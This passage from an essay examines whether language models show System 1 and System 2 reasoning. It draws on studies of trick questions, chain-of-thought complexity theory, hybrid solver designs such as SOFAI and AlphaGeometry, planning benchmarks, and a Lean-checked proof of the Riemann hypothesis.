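| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, reasoning forbidden | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer because they rarely understood the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one problem with "a lot". Tempting answers made up 21 per cent of responses from the mid-sized GPT-3-curie and 70 to 90 per cent from the larger GPT-3-davinci models. Weak arithmetic probably doesn't explain this, since reaching the tempting answer of 30 days also takes a calculation. The behavioural version of the claim predicts that errors will cluster on the tempting answer, and the davinci models made such errors more often than people did.

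The ChatGPT models did much better. They also differed in giving some reasoning without being asked, ChatGPT-3.5 in 97 per cent of its responses and ChatGPT-4 in about 85 per cent. To test whether the reasoning improved their performance, the researchers required one model to write it out and forbade two others from doing so.

When researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each question, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from never writing out its reasoning to always doing so. Right answers rose from 5 to 28 per cent. Tempting wrong answers fell by 51 percentage points, but other errors made up for more than half of that drop because the model often set up or solved the algebra badly.

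To prevent written reasoning, the researchers asked the ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. Both models complied every time. ChatGPT-3.5 had previously written out its reasoning for almost every problem, but its accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95 per cent in the comparison run to 88 per cent.

Results were similar on the 50 semantic illusions, which involve no mathematics. These are questions with a hidden false assumption, like the one about Moses and the Ark. In one, the researchers asked who designed the Sagrada Família but gave the wrong location for the church. When a model gave the tempting answer, "Antoni Gaudí", they reset it and asked where the church was, and counted the first answer as an error only if it then located the church correctly. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer to 72 per cent of the illusions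 and detected the false assumption in 18 per cent, while people gave the tempting answer to 64 per cent. ChatGPT-3.5 detected the false assumption in 74 per cent and ChatGPT-4 in 88 per cent. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its detection rate from 18 to 54 per cent.

All of these models are now several generations old, and the percentages say nothing about how often newer ones fall for such traps.

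### Whether "trained intuition" saves the view

When ChatGPT-4 was forbidden to write out its reasoning, only 10 per cent of its answers were the tempting ones. That share should have been much higher if written reasoning was how it had avoided the traps. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models have "well developed intuitions", like those of a person who has solved many similar problems. In *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), Kosinski says that such models have no "internal reasoning loops" and suggests that their intuitions may be better than ours.

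To support this, the researchers tried to give GPT-3-davinci-003 the same intuitions. Before each problem, they showed it up to 49 solved problems of the same type. Its accuracy rose from 2 to 92 per cent on widget problems after two examples, from 12 to 92 per cent on lily-pad problems after seven, and from 0 to 78 per cent on bat-and-ball problems after 30. On the semantic illusions, ten or more examples raised accuracy from 18 to over 64 per cent.

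These results are weaker support than they seem because each type of reflection problem has a shortcut. A model can solve the widget problems by repeating the time stated in the question and the lily-pad problems by subtracting one from the total. For bat-and-ball problems, it can subtract the known price from the total and halve the result. The examples may have taught the model only these shortcuts.

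The examples were also in the model's context, rather than built into its parameters by training. Hagendorff and colleagues themselves compare that context to an external short-term memory. Solving a problem by consulting 30 worked solutions is a poor model of intuition built up by practice.

Still, psychology gives some support to the idea that intuition can be trained. Practice made visual search automatic in Schneider and Shiffrin's experiments, and most people who solved Bago and De Neys's problems had the right answer from the start. The Hex network learned from a slow search to play well without searching. *ThinkSum* (2022) applies the idea to language models, arguing that System 2 functions are compressed into System 1 intuitions with use, and that larger models can immediately answer questions that smaller ones cannot. A fast process that is right 88 per cent of the time is also consistent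 with Evans and Stanovich's definition.

This explanation fits any accuracy score. Hagendorff and colleagues argue from the design of language models that a direct answer can only come from a process like System 1. A wrong direct answer then counts as falling for the question's trap, a correct one as good intuition, and a wrong answer after a chain of thought as poor System 2 reasoning. Used this way, "System 1" means only that the model wrote no text before its answer, so no test of accuracy could show that the label is mistaken.

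The claim about training is easier to test. If ChatGPT-4's direct answers relied on exposure to similar problems, they should get much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and written reasoning should help more on those. The researchers think exposure probably explains part of the result for the reflection problems, which closely resemble one another, but is less likely to explain the result for the illusions, which are more varied. They couldn't check because OpenAI published little about its training data.

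The 88 per cent could also come from a short calculation rather than an intuition. The bat-and-ball shortcut takes one subtraction and one division, and a network with dozens of layers might carry out both within a forward pass. The study recorded only what the models wrote, and it lists the lack of data on internal activity as a limitation. It also says that it uses words such as "intuition" for convenience, not to equate human and machine processes.

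The study supports the claim about behaviour for GPT-3-davinci-003, which fell into the traps and did better when it wrote out its reasoning. For the ChatGPT models, it found little evidence of two types of process. If the written text served as their working memory, removing it should have made the answers that depended on it much worse, but very few answers got worse.

### Short and long chains of thought

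Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, make the comparison in the opposite direction, using language models as a theory of the human mind. In their account, people act by completing patterns, in effect predicting what someone like them would do in the situation. The same network produces both intuitions, which are very short or immediate completions, and deliberation, which is a long chain of thought.

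In the theory, a long chain of steps needs a mental workspace that holds one step at a time. Rehearsing a list of digits interrupts the chain because the digits keep entering that workspace. Responses that experience has built into the network need few steps, so the rehearsal disrupts them less. The theory therefore explains, without assuming a second system, why a memory task impairs some answers more than others. It also holds that a sequence of steps, even logical steps, becomes automatic when someone repeats it often enough.

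The most original part concerns the feeling of conflict. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the bat-and-ball problem makes both "10 cents" and the start of the algebra likely continuations, and that a person experiences this competition as doubt. The usual measure of how widely probability is spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of continuation i. With two continuations at 0.95 and 0.05, H is about 0.29 bits. At 0.55 and 0.45 it is about 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options. Deliberation is then a learned habit for getting from a high-entropy state to a single answer that the person can defend.

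This is close to De Neys's proposal that people start deliberating when two intuitions are about equally strong. It also covers a case that gave him difficulty, a problem that prompts no particular intuition. The model would then spread probability over many continuations. With 20 equally likely continuations, H is about 4.3 bits, so deliberation would start.

For an actual language model, though, entropy over the next token is an imperfect measure of conflict. A model may put nearly all its probability on the answer 5 cents but split it between responses that start with "5", "Five" and "The". To measure conflict between answers, a researcher would have to group continuations by the answer they lead to. Hagendorff and colleagues' data can't be used for this, because they set the models to always choose the most probable token, which hides how close the alternatives were. Leibo and colleagues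 offer the bat-and-ball case as an illustration, not an experiment.

Their theory also does not assume that longer thinking is better. One of their examples is a person who supports gun control and sees figures suggesting that a ban did not reduce crime. The person works out the ratios correctly, distrusts the result because it contradicts what they believe, and finds a statistical reason to dismiss it. Each step after the calculation makes the conclusion more biased, and being good with numbers helps the person produce a more convincing excuse.

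This account is easier to prove wrong than the explanation from trained intuition, because it implies that a model's uncertainty between answers, measured before it writes anything, should predict which problems benefit from a chain of thought. But it gives up much of what the original view claimed. Leibo and colleagues state that deliberation is "not the action of a separate 'system 2'", and a chain of thought can be any length from a few tokens to many thousands, with no obvious point at which intuition ends and deliberation begins.

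## The view that a model has one system that runs for longer

A reasoning model uses the same parameters whether it answers at once or writes thousands of tokens first, and only the number of steps differs. On this view, a model has one system, and "slow thinking" means letting it run for longer. The idea resembles single-process theories of human thought, but its premise is much easier to establish, because anyone with a copy of a model can check that both modes use the same parameters.

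In products with a separate "thinking" phase, the same system produces both the thinking and the answer. The thinking is usually text between two marker tokens, and the markers affect later tokens only in the way that any other input does.

### Both patterns from one network

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether models reason better when the subject matter of a problem supports the logical answer. Belief bias is one example of such a content effect. They wrote new problems of three kinds, so that the models could not have met them in training, and gave the same problems to people:

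- Simple inferences. The participant completes "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" by choosing between two statements, and the logical choice contradicts common knowledge.
- Syllogisms, both valid and invalid, with believable or unbelievable conclusions.
- Wason's card puzzle, with realistic rules, arbitrary rules or rules containing nonsense words.

The main tests used Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all from 2022 or 2023, so the scores are outdated.

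People and models both did well on the simple inferences, and content did not significantly affect their accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all the models did better when belief and logic agreed. Their main error was to accept invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable.

The card puzzle was harder. Participants had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a guesser had a one-in-six chance of being right, and people overall did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models also tended to do better with realistic rules, and the larger ones generally outperformed the people.

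Lampinen and colleagues also found a link between models' confidence and people's response times. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between a model's chosen answer and the runner-up. Models were less confident on the inferences and syllogisms that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and problem type. The card puzzle showed no such link, and models and people also made different errors on it. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentioned, while models did this less often and were more likely to pick the card that made the "if" part of the rule false.

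Lampinen and colleagues compared fast and slow answers by giving models the card puzzle with and without a prompt for a chain of thought. With the prompt, a strong model that had shown large content effects became fairly accurate on arbitrary and nonsense rules. Such prompts did not always help, and worked best when they included examples of exactly the reasoning the problem required. The researchers conclude that a single network can produce both biased and consistent reasoning "without an explicit secondary symbolic 'system 2'".

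Lampinen and colleagues were arguing against researchers who wanted to add a symbolic program to language models to supply the slow kind of thinking. A single network that produces both patterns of answers is enough to refute the claim that they require two mechanisms. The result is weaker evidence about people because these networks learned from human text and, as Lampinen and colleagues accept, may simply have copied human errors. If the brain does have two systems, a single network could have learned to imitate the output of both.

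### What more steps make possible

"Only the number of steps differs" makes the difference sound small, but for some problems it may decide whether a model can find the answer at all. Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a list of instructions says which places should swap their contents. After four swaps the row might look like this:

| Places that swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
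| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

A model that writes down the order after each swap needs only the most recent line and the next instruction to continue. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but the lines don't get harder to write.

A model that must give the final order immediately has a fixed number of layers in which to combine all the swaps. It can save time by combining them in pairs, in parallel. The first two swaps above, for example, amount to a single rearrangement that sends the first object to third place and moves the next two up by one. The network could then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of n swaps takes about log₂ n rounds this way, or 10 for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. A long enough list will therefore need more rounds than the network can perform, however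 many layers it has. Most complexity theorists believe that no method can handle lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds, but nobody has proved it.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Three classes of problem matter here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow only as a power of the input length n:

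- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n.

The swaps problem is in NC¹, since the pairing method takes about log n rounds. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ translates into a problem about rearranging five objects. So if a TC⁰ circuit could track the five objects, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, but tracking four objects would not be enough for this result.

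In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. The first row of the table below comes from earlier work, much of it their own.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
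| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with working storage of about log n |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the swaps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows rely on a transformer simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording what the machine did. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up the head's past movements to get its current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. So t tokens are enough to simulate t steps of computation.

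*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result using circuits. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the earlier text, and the rest of the layer computes the new value. Each token is then fed back in at the first layer, so the circuit can be as deep as the text is long.

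They also showed why a very short chain adds little. For an input of n tokens, a chain of log₂ n tokens, each either 0 or 1, can take only n forms. If the input has 1,024 tokens, there are 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and a circuit of fixed depth can check them all at once.

These theorems depend on how the researchers model a transformer. Both papers fix the number of layers while the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text length. For their positive results, they also assume an idealised form of attention, which averages over the best-matching positions, and a slightly altered normalisation step. When precision grows this way, Li and colleagues must assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ to show that a direct answer fails on the swaps problem. They don't need that assumption when the number of bits is fixed, as in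 real models, because a direct answer can then solve only problems in AC⁰, and the swaps problem is provably outside that class.

AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory in 2026, so the unproved assumption that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ needs checking. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey from August, lists as open whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would have answered that question, so there was no such proof by then. In November, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discussed two later results from OpenAI and Anthropic. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. The other proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called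 the permanent. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but the refutation shows that widely held beliefs about which problems are hard can be wrong, and Aaronson says it lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent.

One of the November results does bear on a side issue, how many written tokens a model needs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about n tokens can't be enough for every context-free language, the kind of pattern found in nested brackets, unless a computer can recognise all such languages in roughly n² steps. The fastest general method they knew of takes about n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent that describes how the number of steps needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, which would have removed this limit. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has since proved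 that ω is exactly 9/4, so the limit stands unless someone finds a faster method of another kind.

The theorems don't establish where a particular model will fail. A network with several dozen layers might be deep enough for the ten rounds that a thousand swaps require. The positive results show that the right parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the theory to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

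Li and colleagues provide some of that connection with small transformers that they trained from scratch. In their version of the five-object task, each instruction rearranges the whole row. They compared three kinds of training:

1. The network learns to give only the final answer.
2. It also learns to predict every partial result, but can't read those predictions back.
3. It writes each partial result and reads it back.

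Networks solved the task well only with the third kind of training. Without it, accuracy stayed mostly around 20 per cent, which is what guessing among five objects would give. The researchers also tried addition modulo 7, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by seven. A network can do this largely in parallel. Shallow transformers with the second kind of training did well on inputs of moderate length, although writing down the partial sums still helped with long ones.

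This is close to the evidence needed to meet Evans and Stanovich's definition. Without a written store, accuracy falls to chance for one kind of answer but not for another, because of the structure of the problem as well as the length of the input. There is therefore a good case for two types of process in these small networks, but none for two mechanisms, since the same layers do everything. The text itself may not be essential, since *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes networks that take extra steps in sequence without putting them into words.

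A defender of the one-system view can accept that the set of problems a model can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes, because no particular number marks the start of slow thinking. But the defender must then give up the idea that running for longer only makes the same answers more accurate.

### Points between fast and slow

If fast and slow answers come from one system, researchers should be able to find intermediate cases. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues tried to create such cases through training in *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025). They built a set of 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer. One question is "Do you believe you will ace the interview?" The intuitive answer is a confident yes, and the deliberate answer recommends thorough preparation. They then trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to prefer one kind of answer or the other.

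The Llama model trained towards deliberate answers did better at arithmetic. On one set of word problems, the original model scored 90.7 per cent, the deliberate version 94.4 and the intuitive version 77.2. On commonsense questions, the intuitive version beat the original by at most 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also trained seven versions on mixtures of the two kinds of answer, in steps of 12.5 per cent. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along the series, with no sudden jumps.

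Ziabari and colleagues see this as a smooth transition between the two kinds of reasoning. It is weak evidence that there is only one, because a model that used two separate mechanisms in varying proportions would also show a smooth change in average accuracy. The researchers also kept the training answers almost exactly the same length, about 82 tokens for the intuitive ones and 84 for the deliberate ones, so that the models would not simply learn to prefer longer answers. As a result, the training varied the style of the answers but not the number of steps, which is what the one-system view is about.

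Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, varied the amount of text directly. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that normally explores a problem at length in a thinking phase before writing a solution. They filled in the thinking phase with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to the solution.

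On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the model did about as well without the thinking phase as with it, while writing less than a third as much. On the mathematics and coding tests, it did worse without the thinking phase when given a single attempt, but caught up when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of up to 64 attempts succeeded. When they limited both modes to about 700 tokens on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3 per cent without the thinking phase and 28.9 per cent with it.

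That comparison puts the thinking phase at a disadvantage, because the researchers cut the model off at the limit and made it answer at once, often before it had finished exploring. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt. Without a thinking phase, the model still wrote its solution step by step. The experiment therefore shows that useful reasoning can take place outside the part of the text that the developers set aside for thinking, as one would expect if that part is not the work of a separate system. It doesn't show that a reasoning model can do without written reasoning.

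Slow reasoning can also become fast. Ziabari and colleagues mention work by Yu and colleagues (2024), among others, on distilling System 2 reasoning into System 1 models. The model learns from the final answers of a slower procedure, so that it can later give them without the intermediate text. This resembles the training of the Hex network and the way a beginner's laborious reading becomes automatic.

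This too is less of a problem for dual-process theory than it seems, because Evans and Stanovich already count practised skills as Type 1. But distillation does rule out the idea that a task belongs permanently to one type. One model can need slow reasoning for a question that another answers without it, and a model can stop needing it after training.

Not every slow procedure can become fast through training. The second kind of training in Li and colleagues' experiment came close to attempting this, since the network learned from every partial result but had to reach each one in a single pass. It worked for the addition task at moderate lengths but failed for the task with five objects. Human practice also has limits, but for a different reason. In Schneider and Shiffrin's experiments, visual search never became automatic when the targets kept changing, because participants had no stable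 rule to learn. The network had a stable rule but too few layers to apply it.

### The same model under both labels

In 2023, Karpathy said in his lecture slides that language models had only a System 1, and Yao and colleagues compared GPT-4's word-by-word choices to System 1. Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many works make this claim. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, instead calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token. Roitman uses the System 1 label for models that return a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one or a few forward passes.

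Part of the explanation could be that language models changed in those three years. Roitman says that reasoning models have moved further towards System 2. But the guide's list of System 2 machines starts with GPT-4, which Yao and colleagues tested and which already generated text token by token in 2023.

The main change is in what people compare the models with. Yao and colleagues compared token-by-token generation with a search that could weigh alternatives and go back, which made generation look automatic. It looks slow and sequential in Roitman's comparison, which is with a classifier that takes a few hundredths of a second. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to opposite labels because each relies on one feature of the process, and neither feature is enough to meet Evans and Stanovich's definition. Roitman acknowledges this, using the terms as a "conceptual analogy" and not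 claiming that networks think as people do.

Despite this disagreement, the number of forward passes behind an answer is definite, just as a town has a definite population even when people disagree about whether it is large. Roitman's criterion would also work better applied to answers than to machines. When GPT-4 replies with a single token, that token comes from one forward pass, as a classifier's decision does, so the model would count as System 1 for that reply and as System 2 for a long one.

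## The view that System 2 needs a different kind of machine

Some researchers argue that a language model supplies only System 1, however much it writes. They think System 2 requires something built on other principles, such as explicit rules, systematic search, a model of cause and effect, or a separate controller. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, call language models "a giant pseudo System 1". They argue that a model can't be doing principled reasoning by itself because it spends the same time on every token. Their example is deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of facts in first-order logic. No procedure can settle every such question, because some searches for a proof never end, yet a model that has to answer yes or no takes no longer on the hardest case than on the easiest.

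This argument is a good one for direct answers, but it fails for chains of thought, because a model can compute more on a harder question by writing more. Kambhampati and colleagues reply in a footnote that asking for steps, or training a model to write them, changes the original prompt or training. This objection matters less for reasoning models, which write the steps unprompted. The case for a different machine therefore depends on what models get wrong in practice and on what hybrid systems do better.

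### A controller that chooses between solvers

Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, drew "a very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and programs for logic, search and planning. They thought the match was imperfect even for System 1, because human intuition includes common sense and a rough grasp of causes, which machine learning lacked. They left open what should make a machine switch from one system to the other.

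Several of the same researchers, many of them at IBM, proposed an answer the next year. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: the Role of Metacognition*, describe a design called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI", which handles a problem as follows:

1. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience and reports its confidence.
2. A controller makes a quick check. It accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, or if there is too little time or memory to do more.
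3. Otherwise the controller estimates how much better a slow solver would do, and at what cost.
4. The slow solver runs only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost.

The estimates come from a "model of self", which records each solver's past performance and the resources it used, and a "model of the world", which describes the tasks and the available actions. De Neys had objected that System 2 can't detect a conflict with its own conclusion before reaching that conclusion. SOFAI avoids this difficulty because the controller needs only the slow solver's past record. But the researchers assume that the system has already been given exactly the same problem often enough to have a record. The design is therefore least useful on unfamiliar problems, which are supposed to be the main reason people need System 2.

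Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, tested the design on a 9-by-9 grid. The program had to reach a goal cell, losing 4 points for each move and 50 for each rule it broke, such as entering a forbidden cell. The fast solver chose the move with the best record. The slow solver used decision field theory, a psychological model in which preferences build up as attention shifts between aims. When the quick check failed, the controller called the slow solver if

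(R_slow − R_fast) / C > t

where R_slow and R_fast are the expected rewards, t is a threshold, and C is the time the slow solver usually needs divided by the time left, which must not exceed 1. Suppose the slow solver needs 2 seconds and 10 remain, so that C is 0.2. If its move should lose 40 points and the fast solver's move 60, the left side is 20 / 0.2 = 100. In the reported runs t was 0. Dividing by a positive cost can't turn a loss into a gain, so the controller called the slow solver whenever it expected any improvement and had the time.

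At first the slow solver made most of the moves. The fast solver learned from them, and after about 450 of the 1,000 journeys it was making the majority. This shift resembles the way practice makes a skill automatic. A fast solver working alone did badly throughout, because it had only its own poor moves to learn from. The researchers also report that the combined system's paths were more human-like than the fast solver's. However, the "human" paths came from decision field theory, the same model that served as the slow solver, so the comparison is little evidence of how people behave.

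By 2025 the slow solver was itself a language model. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model, as the fast solver, with its thinking mode off. The slow solver was either DeepSeek R1 8B or the same Granite model with its thinking mode on. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. After each attempt, ordinary code listed the links that broke the rule, and the fast model tried again, up to 15 times, before the slow one took over.

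On networks of 25 points, the combination solved 42 per cent of problems and DeepSeek R1 8B alone solved 2 per cent. On repairing faulty Python programs, the figures were 70 and 37 per cent. But DeepSeek R1 8B received no error reports when it worked alone, so the checking code may account for much of the gap. When Granite fills both roles, that code and the controller around it are the only parts that are not a language model.

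### Rules above a language model

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun argues in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024) that language models capture human intuition well, since both work by association, pick up statistical patterns from repeated experience and often fail to follow rules strictly. In his view, the models lack explicit thought, which he, like Sloman, identifies with symbols and rules rather than slowness.

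Sun's remedy builds on Clarion, a computer model of the mind with separate parts for action, for reasoning and memory, for motivation, and for monitoring the rest. Each part has two levels. In the upper level, each concept is a single node, and explicit rules connect the nodes. In the lower level, a neural network represents the same concept as a pattern across many units. Activating one representation can activate the other. Clarion can extract rules from what its lower level has learned, and frequently used rules gradually become habits in the lower level. In a new version, Clarion_L, language models replace the lower-level networks.

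Sun's evidence that the combination works comes from earlier versions of Clarion and from other groups' hybrid systems. To show that language models capture intuition, Sun cites an early version of the study by Lampinen and colleagues, who drew the opposite conclusion about whether a separate symbolic system is needed. Sun concedes that larger models may one day handle all symbolic reasoning, but would still keep the rules separate because separate rules are easier for people to inspect and control. That is a sensible reason to build a hybrid, but it doesn't bear on whether a model without separate rules does Type 2 thinking. Sun also argues that a mind must monitor itself and retain what it learns from a single example, which is more relevant to that question.

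The two mechanisms can both be neural, with no symbolic component. In *AI Mental Models*, Laurence Anthony (2026) built an intuition pathway and a deliberation pathway into a neural network with 635 parameters. The network predicted how people respond to the 64 classic syllogisms, where the options were eight possible conclusions and "no valid conclusion". Both pathways received the same input, but the deliberation pathway could blend five internal states, weighted by a learned gate. The table shows how closely the predictions matched human responses to syllogisms the network had not seen in training.

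| Network | Parameters | Correlation with human responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,505 | 0.71 |
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.73 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.82 |

The deliberation pathway improved most at predicting how often people answer "no valid conclusion", which requires rejecting a tempting conclusion. Its five states also developed different functions. In one run, removing the most active state cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing another had no effect.

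The pathways' labels overstate what the design does, as Anthony largely acknowledges. The deliberation pathway computes its output in one pass, as the intuition pathway does, but with nearly three times as many parameters. It doesn't build alternatives, look for counterexamples or revise a first answer. Its advantage over the ordinary network was not statistically significant. Both pathways also learned to predict human responses, including mistakes, so a higher correlation with those responses doesn't mean better logic. The study shows that a network with two pathways can fit human data well, but neither pathway does the slower kind of thinking.

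### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, is the clearest working example of a language model paired with a different kind of program. It proves geometry theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how the two parts alternate:

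1. A symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to the given facts and adds every new fact that follows.
2. If it reaches the theorem, the proof is complete. If it runs out of new facts first, it stops.
3. The language model then proposes one addition to the diagram, such as a new point.
4. The engine starts again with the larger diagram.

One example is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC. An engine may be unable to deduce anything useful from the triangle alone. If the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

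AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, according to *AlphaGeometry, a system that nears expert proficiency in proving complex geometry theorems*. Without the language model, its proof finder solved 14, while the best earlier system solved 10 and human gold medallists averaged 25.9. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that a successor solved 84 per cent of the Olympiad geometry problems from a 25-year period, up from 54 per cent for the original.

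In a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*, DeepMind explained the pairing by saying that language models quickly predict useful additions but often can't reason rigorously. On this account, the language model is System 1 and the engine is System 2, which fits Sloman's division between association and rules but fits Evans and Stanovich's definition less well. The engine runs automatically whenever it has facts to work on and never works from a supposition of its own. The language model supplies the new geometric point, which is the step that takes ingenuity. AlphaGeometry's two mechanisms depend on each other, but they don't divide the work as Type 1 and Type 2 thinking do.

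### Guesses and outside checks

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a system in which a language model generates a complete candidate plan and outside programs check it. A controller combines the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every program that tests correctness accepts the plan. An accepted plan is correct if the programs' description of the task is correct, but the model may never produce a plan that passes.

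Their evidence came from models of 2023 and 2024. In Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker, it solved 82 per cent, but only about 10 per cent when misleading words replaced the names of the actions and objects. That change makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. Having GPT-4 check its own answers instead made the results worse on network colouring, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

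Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that training a model on planning problems only turns planning into approximate recall, much as practice moves a skill from System 2 to System 1. This argument, like the appeal to trained intuition for ChatGPT-4, could explain away any success unless the model also succeeds on problems unlike those it was trained on.

Later models did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview made the first real progress on the disguised problems, although its gains did not hold up on longer ones. It recommends using such models as better but still fallible guessers. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, and its current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The models had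 no tools, and a checker judged only their finished plans. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

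Familiar names still helped the models, much as familiar content helps people with logic puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random names replaced the familiar ones, though it wrote substantially more reasoning. It sometimes recognised a well-known puzzle behind the random names, which could have helped it. But in the four kinds of task it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

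These results refute the claim that a language model can't plan without outside help, and simple recall is a poor explanation for them because the problems were new. The models still can't guarantee a valid plan, and the planning program solves many of the tasks in seconds on a single processor. Outside help also improves some models' results far more than others'. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), adding a formal planning method greatly improved GPT-5.4's results, and it then solved every problem in three of four test sets. Gemini 3 Flash already averaged about 97 per cent without the method and hardly changed with it.

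### The Riemann hypothesis and the Lean checker

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

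A supporter of the two-machine view can argue that Lean supplied the System 2. Claude and Alpöge found the proof, and Lean, a program with explicit rules, checked it, much as Kambhampati and colleagues recommended. No person could have checked 17 million lines by hand, so the certainty of the result comes from Lean.

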